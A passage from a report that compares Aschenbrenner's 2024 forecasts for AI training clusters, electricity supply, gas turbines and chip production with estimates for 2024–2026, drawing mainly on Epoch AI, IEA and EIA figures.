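Musk's announcements were much further ahead of construction. In January 2026 he wrote on X that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW by April, according to the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg. Epoch AI replied that the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the planned 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026).

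Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power that month, or about 335 MW with cooling, so Musk's figure was three times too high. The details in the 24.kg story also support a lower figure, since it lists seven 35 MW gas turbines at the site, 245 MW in total, and batteries to smooth the peaks. Musk had promised 1.5 GW for April, but the site could draw only about 0.7 GW then. It passed 1 GW in June and, by Epoch AI's estimates, 1.5 GW only in the autumn.

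Colossus 2 was still built very quickly. It went from cleared land to 1 GW of facility power in about 15 and a half months, compared with the 12 xAI had projected. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29.

### The cost per gigawatt

Every cost in the table of sites comes from Epoch AI's formula of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whichever chips the owner installed, so the costs per gigawatt cannot show who built more cheaply. Per gigawatt of facility power, the formula gives about $32 billion for hyperscalers and $27 billion for other owners, only because the two groups have different multipliers for converting IT power to facility power.

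Epoch AI defends the single price by pointing out that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. It acknowledges that hardware discounts, local wages and tax breaks make real costs vary widely. The figures represent the capital needed to open a site, and an owner that borrowed the money may not repay it for years.

Owners rarely publish cost figures, and the ones they do publish are hard to compare. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gave $11 billion for the New Carlisle campus, while Epoch AI estimates $39 billion for the part that is open. The $11 billion probably leaves out the chips. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, the open part would have cost about $12 billion without chips. But DataCenterNews expected the finished campus to draw 2.2 GW, and $11 billion would be low for a campus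 of that size even without chips.

These uncertainties make little difference for the 2026 step. Even if Epoch AI's cost estimates were off by a factor of two, the largest sites would still have cost tens of billions of dollars.

Epoch AI's estimates imply a price of about $53,000 per H100-equivalent at Colossus 1 in 2024 and about $31,000 at Abilene in 2026. Computing per dollar therefore grew by nearly 30 percent a year, a little below the 35 percent Aschenbrenner assumed. But the formula behind these estimates uses a fixed price per watt, so the gain reflects only the chips' better efficiency and would miss any change in what Nvidia charges.

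### Whether a site is a training cluster

A site with a million H100-equivalents meets Aschenbrenner's description only if a developer can use them together. Three companies share Colossus 2, including Anthropic, which started using it in June 2026, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but Anthropic, a competitor, took over all of it in May, with more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Quartz.

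A data center with several tenants can still be a single cluster if one fast network connects all its chips, because the owner could run a single job on them and rent them out in parts at other times. Satellite images cannot show whether such a network exists. SpaceX's filing refers to a "second cluster" of 110,000 processors, which suggests that Colossus 2 grew in separate blocks. Each of the first two blocks has about 278,000 H100-equivalents, just under the 300,000 or so that would count toward the 2026 step.

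Abilene is a better candidate because OpenAI is its only user, and Epoch AI expects the site to host OpenAI's largest cluster. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 run there used at most 255,000 H100-equivalents. The last buildings probably opened only in November, so OpenAI has had little time to train anything on the whole site. Anthropic is the only user of New Carlisle, but agreements between AI companies and their landlords are often secret, and it is unclear how much of the site Anthropic uses for training and how much for serving customers.

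Developers have also begun to link distant sites. The linked Fairwater sites can work as a "virtual supercomputer" on one training job, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Together the two sites have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, 1,005 MW of IT power and an estimated cost of $38 billion, which would satisfy every part of the 2026 step. Amazon has done something similar for Anthropic with Project Rainier, which had 1 million Trainium2 chips in three states by October 2025, according to Albergotti's *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (2025). New Carlisle is the main site, and a Mississippi campus with 214,000 H100-equivalents is a likely second, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026). Together they would have just over a million H100-equivalents.

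Linked sites do not meet a step defined for a single cluster, although they may serve a developer nearly as well. Microsoft's account suggests that each Fairwater site can work as a single cluster, since connecting sites in two states is harder than connecting buildings on one campus. The Atlanta site, with 769,000 H100-equivalents, would then count toward the step without Wisconsin. However, Microsoft has only described the network's purpose and has not identified a model that it or OpenAI trained on the whole site.

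The 2026 step is therefore *partly met*. Sites of the right size, power and cost are running, but the largest training jobs with public evidence used between 150,000 and 255,000 H100-equivalents. The verdict would change to *met* if OpenAI trained a model on all eight buildings at Abilene before the end of the year.

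## Power: electricity supply for AI compared with the projections

Three AI data centers passed 1 GW of facility power in 2026. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on the supply side, a bigger obstacle than chips. He thought the United States could overcome it with its own natural gas, and expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent before the end of the decade.

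### AI's share of electricity

Aschenbrenner's table gives the world's AI power demand as a percentage of American electricity production, rising from 1–2 percent in 2024 to 100 percent in 2030. He put American production at 4,250 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. That is an average of 485 GW, so the 5 percent he projected for 2026 is about 24 GW.

His shares refer to electricity over a whole year, so they should be compared with what AI data centers actually use, which is less than their capacity. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other overhead. Some of those chips were probably not yet installed in data centers, and the rest do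 not all run at full power at once.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's estimate for 2025 as 155 TWh, an average power of just under 18 GW.

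The two estimates are reasonably consistent. Ostrovsky (2026) found in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power requirements of AI data centers had roughly doubled every year. If capacity doubled to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW over the year, and 18 GW of use would be about 80 percent of that average.

Nobody has a full-year figure for 2026 yet, but we can estimate it in three ways. If AI-focused data centers grew by another 50 percent, they would use about 230 TWh, or 27 GW. The research firm Gartner forecast that AI servers would use 31 percent of the 565 TWh that all data centers use in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 175 TWh without cooling, or about 270 TWh with a proportional share of the cooling. If the 30 GW of chip capacity doubles again during 2026 and data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of it, their average use would be 26 to 35 GW.

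| Year | Share of US electricity, projected in 2024 | The same in TWh | The same in GW, running continuously | Estimated AI consumption worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1–2% | 43–85 | 5–10 | About 100 TWh (12 GW) |
| 2025 | None | | | 155 TWh (18 GW) |
| 2026 | 5% | 213 | 24 | 175–300 TWh (20–35 GW) |
| 2028 | 20% | 850 | 97 | Not yet due |
| 2030 | 100% | 4,250 | 485 | Not yet due |

All the estimates for 2024 and 2026 are within a factor of two of his figures, so both steps are *met*. The comparison makes his projections look slightly more accurate than they were, because his shares leave out chips from earlier years. If chips from 2024 and 2025 are included, his assumptions imply about 45 GW of capacity at the end of 2026. Doubling Epoch AI's 30 GW gives 60 GW, which is still within a factor of two.

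Only part of this demand falls on American power plants. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity in 2025 and that all data centers used 5 percent. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026) gives a higher share for all data centers, citing another IEA publication. Researchers also count in different ways. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* (2026), the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory starts from equipment shipments, while EPRI, the power industry's research institute, starts from existing and announced construction projects. Only some totals include cryptocurrency mining.

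To reach the next step, 20 percent of the American total in 2028, AI data centers would need about 850 TWh, nearly four times the 230 TWh they would use in 2026 after a second year of 50 percent growth. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is only 465 TWh, about a tenth of what Aschenbrenner expected that year, although Our World in Data notes that some people consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. Epoch AI and EPRI considered it plausible in 2025 that AI capacity would exceed 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with over 50 GW in the United States. Even 100 GW would be about a fifth of Aschenbrenner's figure.

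### Growth in American electricity generation

The October 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put US electricity generation at 4,309 TWh in 2024 and 4,430 TWh in 2025, an increase of 2.8 percent. It forecast 4,545 TWh for 2026, a further increase of 2.6 percent, and 4,613 TWh for 2027.

That is 5.5 percent growth in two years, about as much as in the decade before Aschenbrenner wrote. Utilities had just raised their forecast for the next five years from 2.6 percent to 4.7 percent, and he complained that they were "barely pricing in what's coming". He was right, since the country has already passed 4.7 percent.

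AI accounts for only part of the increase. The Deep Dive reported that data centers of all kinds drove about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025. If American AI data centers grew by 50 percent, as AI data centers elsewhere did, they added about 30 TWh, or a quarter of that year's increase in generation. In the third quarter of 2026, a hot summer also pushed national consumption 4 percent above the year before, and households increased their use more than businesses did.

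He forecast that generation would grow by tens of percent over the decade. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, it would be about 17 percent higher in 2030 than in 2024. To reach 20 percent, it would have to grow almost 4 percent a year after 2027, and the EIA expects power-sector generation to grow only 1.2 percent in 2027. The step is *not yet due*, but growth so far suggests a result at the bottom of his range or just under it.

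Demand from announced projects has also arrived later than forecasters assumed. In December 2025 the EIA lowered its forecast of generation growth for 2026 after looking at how much demand from large customers had come online. In September 2026 it cut its 2027 sales forecast for the region that includes Texas from 829 TWh to 790 TWh.

### The natural gas argument

Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas to supply the power. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day in 2024. He estimated that this could fuel just under 150 GW of simple generators or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine.

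He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet of gas a day. By his own figures, their total output of 12 billion cubic feet a day would supply only about 50 GW of generators or 83 GW of combined-cycle plants. A 100 GW cluster would need about 2,400 wells with generators or 1,440 with combined-cycle plants. He also wrote that one drilling rig could replace the wells as they ran down, but at his figure of 20 billion cubic feet over the life of a well, it would take about seven rigs.

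The corrections make little difference to his conclusion. The 40 extra rigs he assumed, each drilling three wells a month, would take 12 to 20 months instead of 10, and the Marcellus had about 80 rigs working as recently as 2019. Gas does not look scarce in 2026 either. American power plants are on course to burn a record 37.4 billion cubic feet a day, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), and the EIA still expects low gas prices this winter. But 100 GW of combined-cycle plants would need another 14 billion cubic feet a day, raising power plants' gas use by almost 40 percent.

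He put the cost of the plants at about $100 billion, or just under $1,000 per kilowatt. The cost would be higher today. Scott Strazik, chief executive of the American turbine maker GE Vernova, said in December that the company charges 10 to 20 percent more for new gas contracts than it did at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). A data center that relies on its own gas plant also needs spare turbines, because some will be out of service and the load swings sharply. The IEA estimates that the owner must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center needs. With that extra capacity, and if the price rise applied to the whole plant, 100 GW of supply would cost about $140 billion to $200 billion.

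Even at twice his estimate, power plants would be a small part of the total cost. A 100 GW cluster would cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion at recent prices per gigawatt, so even $300 billion for power plants would be unlikely to stop anyone who could afford the rest.

The projection was weakest on timing. Aschenbrenner wrote that companies could build a combined-cycle plant in about two years, and generators even faster. He expected turbines to be the hard part but thought the industry could make enough of them. The IEA found that orders then rose 70 percent in 2025, and buyers now have to wait years before construction can start. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company had reached that backlog in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031. Orders and reservations reached 122 GW in October, with a target of at least 130 GW by the end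 of the year (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). Strazik expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would mean the company had sold nearly all its output through 2032.

GE Vernova plans to produce 30 GW a year by 2030 for customers worldwide. A 100 GW cluster would take more than three years of that output. Strazik said the company was not capping production at 30 GW, but it has no plans to invest more to meet current demand.

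SoftBank's order is an example of how long a very large customer can wait. SoftBank has a contract for just under 8 GW of equipment at one site in Ohio, presumably the Pike County campus that OpenAI is leasing, and has paid more than half the price. GE Vernova does not expect to ship much of it until 2028 and 2029.

SemiAnalysis examined data on 40,000 generators and forecast that the United States would add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with additions picking up only in 2028. At less than 10 GW a year, building enough gas plants to power one 100 GW cluster would take more than a decade.

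In the meantime, existing gas plants can run for more hours. In a February 2026 forecast, the EIA (2026) expected gas generation to rise 1.7 percent between 2025 and 2027, but 7.3 percent if electricity demand grew faster. The difference is 94 TWh, or nearly 11 GW running continuously. Few new gas plants will open by then, so existing plants would have to supply most of that.

Aschenbrenner had worried that the climate pledges of Microsoft, Google and Amazon would keep them from using gas. The pledges have mattered less than he feared. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blog review of his forecasts, lists ten gas plants for Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana and a 5 GW project in West Texas by Microsoft, the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1. Ostrovsky estimates that data centers got about 65 percent of their electricity from nonrenewable sources in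 2026, up from 60 percent in 2020.

### Gas turbines on site

Developers of new data centers often have to wait for the grid operator to study their request and build the lines. Some have avoided the wait by installing gas turbines next to the building, an arrangement called "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. xAI was the first to do this on a large scale, bringing a 140 MW data center in Memphis into operation in 122 days.

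The turbines xAI installed to get power quickly reportedly lacked pollution controls. In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers working with TIME magazine found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. Many other data centers have not had this problem because they are far from towns or use the grid.

Developers have proposed far more on-site power than they are building. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, put the American pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centers at 47 GW. Satellite images showed that about one-fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. Another summary of IEA work, *The IEA Weighs in*, gives 70 GW of proposed on-site capacity of all kinds and 5.6 GW under construction.

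The consultancy Uptime Institute is similarly cautious about data center plans in general. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts 181 GW of projects announced in 2025 alone, about twice the total for 2024. About two-thirds of the 2025 proposals rely on the grid alone, but the seven largest AI campuses on the list, six of them in North America, would have 45 GW of their own generation. Uptime expects only a quarter of the planned capacity to come into use, since half of the projects will probably go ahead and half of those will reach their full size.

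The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that on-site power is faster at large scale, because developers who avoid the grid have to wait for turbines instead. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and thinks on-site generation will be the main way around the grid's limits. The Memphis site is evidence for that view at a scale of a few hundred megawatts, where small turbines are enough. SoftBank's delivery dates suggest that the IEA's doubts are better founded for sites of several gigawatts.

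### Amazon's nuclear campus in Pennsylvania

A developer can also connect directly to a power plant that is already running. In 2024 Aschenbrenner cited Amazon's purchase of a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as a sign that gigawatt clusters were on the way. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, sold Amazon the campus. Amazon could buy up to 960 MW of the plant's 2.5 GW.

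Amazon's direct connection was meant to save on grid costs and guarantee a steady supply. Two utilities objected and asked regulators to hold Amazon to the 300 MW it was already allowed, according to the 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They argued that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the costs of a grid it still depended on.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, rejected the proposal by two votes to one in November 2024. The proposal would have raised the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW, but the applicants had not shown that the site needed special terms. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon replaced the arrangement with a contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. The local utility will deliver the electricity over the grid, which removes the objection about grid costs.

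Amazon eventually got a contract for twice as much power, so the ruling hardly hurt it. But Susquehanna has been running since the 1980s, so a contract for its output adds nothing to the country's supply, and other customers have to replace the power Amazon takes. Sevilla and colleagues had already doubted that existing plants could support many such deals, since long-term contracts cover much of their output.

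### Grid and permitting rules

Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building AI data centers in the United States "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, environmental reviews, permitting, utility regulation and FERC's rules for transmission lines. The federal government has since moved partly in the direction he wanted. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and in July ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. In December 2025 FERC told PJM, the operator of the largest American grid, to write clear rules for customers that connect beside a power plant.

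Other measures have slowed supply or put conditions on demand. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for new wind and solar farms, the sources that were growing fastest. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that requires new customers of 75 MW or more to help pay for their grid connections and to cut their power use in an emergency. Local opposition has also grown, as the ballot measures of November 2026 showed.

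The main weakness in Aschenbrenner's claim that the barriers are self-made is that easier permits cannot produce turbines or transformers. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that even basic equipment is in short supply and that deregulation will not fix this within the next few years. The bottlenecks listed by the IEA include turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, and only the last two depend mainly on regulators.

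PJM's area, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, shows the most visible strain. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, PJM could not buy enough capacity in 2025. The auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable service, as EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026) reported. That shortfall is roughly the output of seven large reactors.

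The EIA expects wholesale prices in PJM to be 41 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Observers disagree about how much of the increase is due to data centers. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of an earlier 76 percent price jump to them. Some instead blamed PJM's demand forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers.

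### Flexible demand, batteries and solar

Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. If data centers used less power during those peak hours, operators could connect many more of them without building new plants. Ostrovsky estimates that cutting data centers' annual consumption by 0.25 percent, or about 22 hours at full power, would free 76 GW of capacity in the United States. That is about three times the 24 GW that Aschenbrenner projected for the whole world in 2026.

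Hyperdimensional considers this worth pursuing, since the main drawback would be slower and less reliable AI services on a few very hot days. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to data centers that agree to such cuts. But a developer with billions of dollars of chips loses money whenever they are idle, and Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Flexible demand also doesn't help a site with no line to the grid.

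Batteries could let a data center draw less power from the grid without stopping its chips. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, largely because AI workloads can change a site's power use by more than half of its capacity within a second. Most batteries run down after a few hours, so they can cover an evening peak but not several days of bad weather.

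Aschenbrenner thought solar power with batteries was possible but "rougher" than gas. Nationally, the growth has been in solar. The EIA puts American solar capacity at 152 GW in 2025 and forecasts 182 GW in 2026 and 223 GW in 2027. The SUN DAY Campaign, a renewable energy group, reads the EIA's data as showing that solar, wind and batteries will supply almost all net new capacity in 2026 (*EIA Foresees 99% of Net New Generating Capacity in 2026*, North American Clean Energy).

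Capacity figures overstate solar's output, because panels produce only about a quarter of their maximum on average. The 30 GW of solar added in 2026 will generate about as much as 7 or 8 GW of gas plants running nonstop. That is still comparable to the gas capacity SemiAnalysis expects for the year, and solar farms do not have to wait for turbines. Solar alone cannot supply a training cluster through the night, so most of it will reach data centers as part of the grid's mix.

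### Whether power was the tightest constraint

Dubach counts the emphasis on power among Aschenbrenner's successes. Four Epoch AI researchers argued the opposite in December 2025 in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?"

The case for their view is that developers can afford to outbid almost everyone for electricity. At the EIA's average wholesale price for 2026, $52 per megawatt-hour, running 1 GW all year costs about $460 million, less than 2 percent of the roughly $30 billion cost of building a gigawatt of AI data center. A developer could pay several times the market price for electricity, or buy inefficient turbines, with little effect on the total cost.

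The 2026 record fits this view better than Aschenbrenner's. Worldwide AI consumption has reached about the level he projected, and the gigawatt sites that opened this year were only a few months behind forecast. Power affected where developers built and how they supplied their sites, but it did not keep the industry from roughly meeting his timetable. Chips were scarce too, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027.

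High prices help less over the next two years because large turbines ordered from GE Vernova now will arrive in 2030 at the earliest, unless another customer gives up its place. Clusters due in 2028 will therefore have to use equipment that developers have already reserved, smaller generators, or spare grid power.

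## Chips: production of AI processors compared with the projections

Aschenbrenner expected chips to limit AI less than power would. AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced silicon in 2024, so he thought it could grow by taking a larger share, reaching about 25 percent of the company's 2024 capacity by 2026 and the equivalent of all of it by 2028. In the near term, he expected packaging and memory to limit production.

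An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: processors (logic dies), high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. TSMC prints the dies on silicon wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the completed chip ships and starts packaging about eight weeks before it ships.

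### Shipments from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimates the number of chips from revenue, prices and company statements, then converts them to H100-equivalents. The estimates count chips that customers have received, whether or not they are running. For most estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable and the Amazon ones the least.

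Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents for 2024. Nvidia accounts for 3.3 million, Google for 0.7 million, AMD and Amazon for a little over 0.5 million each, and Huawei for 0.2 million. In March, after Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's total Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Most of that cut falls in 2025, so it lowers the 2024 total by only about 0.1 million.

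The 2024 step is *met*, at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range of 5–10 million. He had expected Nvidia to ship about 5 million data-center chips that year, but it shipped an estimated 3.8 million. A quarter of those were H20s, a model for the Chinese market with only about 15 percent of the computing power of an H100.

Shipments then grew faster than he had assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put deliveries since 2022 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but its data covered little of the last quarter of 2025. By May 2026, with that quarter included, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had raised the total to about 20 million. It estimated that the computing capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024, which implies 13 million to 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

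Nobody has published a total for 2026, but at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the industry would ship 30 million to 35 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which gives that rate. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

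Google's chip shipments fit that pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU processors to Google in the third quarter of 2026. They amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than a third of what the whole industry shipped in 2024. The number of chips rose only 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful models.

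Packaging capacity suggests a lower total for 2026. Published figures imply that TSMC's average CoWoS capacity this year is about 1.6 times what it was in 2025. If each packaged wafer carried no more computing than in 2025, the industry would ship about 21 million H100-equivalents. That is probably too low, since Google's newer chips alone do much more computing than the ones they replaced.

| Year | Projected in 2024 | Estimated shipments | Verdict |
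|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | 5.3 million | Met |
| 2025 | None | 13–14 million | None |
| 2026 | Tens of millions (his other columns imply about 25 million) | 21–35 million | Met |
| 2028 | About 100 million | | Not yet due |

The 2026 step is *met* at either end of the range. However, the H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, and a chip that serves a finished model to users often spends its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI also rates chips on how well they run AI agents, which includes the effects of memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

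### Nvidia's results and AMD's forecast

In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that analysts at banks and brokerages expected Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be perhaps $120 billion to $130 billion. He thought it "pretty obvious" that it would exceed $200 billion.

He was right. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $131.4 billion in the first three quarters of its financial year from February 2025 to January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Other products brought in a little over $5 billion a quarter. Later growth figures imply that total revenue in the third quarter was about $57 billion. Even if the fourth quarter had only matched that, the year's total would have been about $205 billion, more than 60 percent above the middle of the analysts' range.

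Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Aschenbrenner's investment table started from data-center sales of about $100 billion a year, which Nvidia now exceeds in a single quarter. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the quarter's total. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose purchases nearly tripled in a year.

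The $107.6 billion covers networking equipment as well as AI chips, and Nvidia has begun selling its Vera processors, which are general-purpose CPUs, on their own. In the last three financial years that Epoch AI breaks down, computing products made up 82 to 89 percent of data-center revenue. At similar shares, they would have brought in $88 billion to $96 billion in the October quarter.

That revenue gives a rough check on the shipment estimates. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, the main model of late 2025, at $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $88 billion to $96 billion is enough for a little over 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's 2 million brings the total to more than 7 million in about a quarter, before counting AMD, Amazon or Huawei. The 2.5-fold growth rate gives about 8 million for all five designers in the third quarter, so the upper half of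 the 2026 range looks more likely than the lower half. This assumes that Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, costs about as much per unit of computing as the B300.

AMD's forecast of $400 billion of AI chips in 2027, which Aschenbrenner cited, now looks modest, even though AMD benefits if investors expect a large market. Nvidia's computing sales were already running at $350 billion to $380 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the quarter that ended around the same time, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom had expected networking to make up about 40 percent of its AI revenue in the spring. If that share still holds, it sells about $13 billion of processors a quarter.

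Nvidia and Broadcom together are selling AI processors at a rate of $400 billion to $430 billion a year, and AMD's sales would add to this. The comparison with the forecast is loose, because Nvidia's computing revenue includes some CPUs and Broadcom charges Google less than an outside buyer would pay for a comparable chip. The forecast is for 2027, so it is *not yet due*, but sales would fall short of it only if the market stopped growing. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75 percent in the financial year that begins in February 2027.

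### TSMC's wafers

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 400,000 leading-edge wafers a month at TSMC consisted of 150,000 on the 5-nanometer process used for the H100, 100,000 on the newer 3-nanometer process and 150,000 on the older 7-nanometer process. At 35 H100s per wafer, 5 million to 10 million H100s take 143,000 to 286,000 wafers, or 3 to 6 percent of a year's total. Excluding the 7-nanometer wafers raises the share to the 5–10 percent in his table.

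Whether to count the 7-nanometer process matters more for 2028, when 100 million H100-equivalents would take 95 percent of a year's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers but 60 percent across all three processes.

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output by dividing its revenue from each process by a price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer. By that method, TSMC shipped 2.2 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometers in 2024, or 187,000 a month, 25% below Aschenbrenner's figure of 250,000. His figure included 3-nanometer capacity that TSMC was still adding, and factories do not always run at capacity. By the second quarter of 2025, TSMC's output had passed his figure.

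His estimate of 35 H100s per wafer has held up well. In 2024, the four large American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 7 percent of the 2.5 million such wafers made worldwide, or roughly 180,000. They shipped 5.1 million H100-equivalents that year, about 29 per wafer. In 2025, they used about 10 percent of 3.8 million wafers and shipped about 34 H100-equivalents per wafer. These ratios slightly understate output per wafer, because some of the wafers went into chips that Nvidia could not sell in China.

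Epoch AI estimates the AI share in 2025 at 10 percent with its detailed method, about 11 percent in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and 12 percent in an analysis that assumes a longer delay between wafer and finished chip. By any of these estimates, AI chips used only a small share of advanced silicon. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than the four AI designers combined.

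No source gives AI's share of TSMC's capacity for 2026. At 35 H100-equivalents per wafer, the estimated shipments of 21 million to 35 million H100-equivalents take 0.6 million to 1 million wafers. Aschenbrenner's percentages refer to TSMC's capacity in 2024, which he estimated at 3 million wafers a year, so AI is using the equivalent of 20 to 33 percent of it. The step of about 25 percent is *met*, although this calculation is based on the shipment estimates and adds little evidence beyond them. The share will be lower if Rubin chips do more computing per wafer.

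AI's share of what TSMC and its rivals actually make in 2026 is smaller, probably between 10 and 23 percent, because these companies have expanded. TSMC's output at its two newest processes, 3 and 5 nanometers, rose 53 percent in 2025. Aschenbrenner wrote that TSMC had roughly doubled its revenue in five years and would have to grow at least twice as fast. Output at the two processes grew that fast in 2025, but the newest processes usually grow faster than the company as a whole. Aschenbrenner also complained that TSMC expected AI to grow by "only" 50 percent a year. The number of wafers used by AI designers roughly doubled in 2025.

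Aschenbrenner also explained why AI could run short of power while using so little silicon. Smartphones accounted for nearly half of demand for leading-edge chips, but their chips are designed to save energy and are idle most of the time. AI data centers run an equal area of silicon at close to full power all day.

Silicon was also the easiest input for AI companies to get more of. AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for wafers TSMC could already make, while more packaging or memory required new production lines. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a tighter limit over the next few years, because Nvidia's Rubin uses the 3-nanometer process, where AI designers have to compete with Apple.

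### Packaging and memory

CoWoS packaging was the first of the three inputs to run short. The four American designers took 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity during 2025, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent from the second quarter on.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
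| Wafers at 3 and 5 nanometers, worldwide | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | No figure |
| Share used by the four designers | 7% | 10–12% | 10–23% (estimate) |
| CoWoS capacity at year-end, wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) |
| High-bandwidth memory market | $18 billion | $35 billion | No figure |
| Share used by the four designers | 66% | 90% | No figure |

TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so its capacity will have grown about sevenfold in three years if the 2026 forecast is right. TSMC does not publish these numbers, and Epoch AI takes them from industry analysts. Aschenbrenner called packaging and memory "comparatively 'easy' to scale", which has proved correct for packaging.

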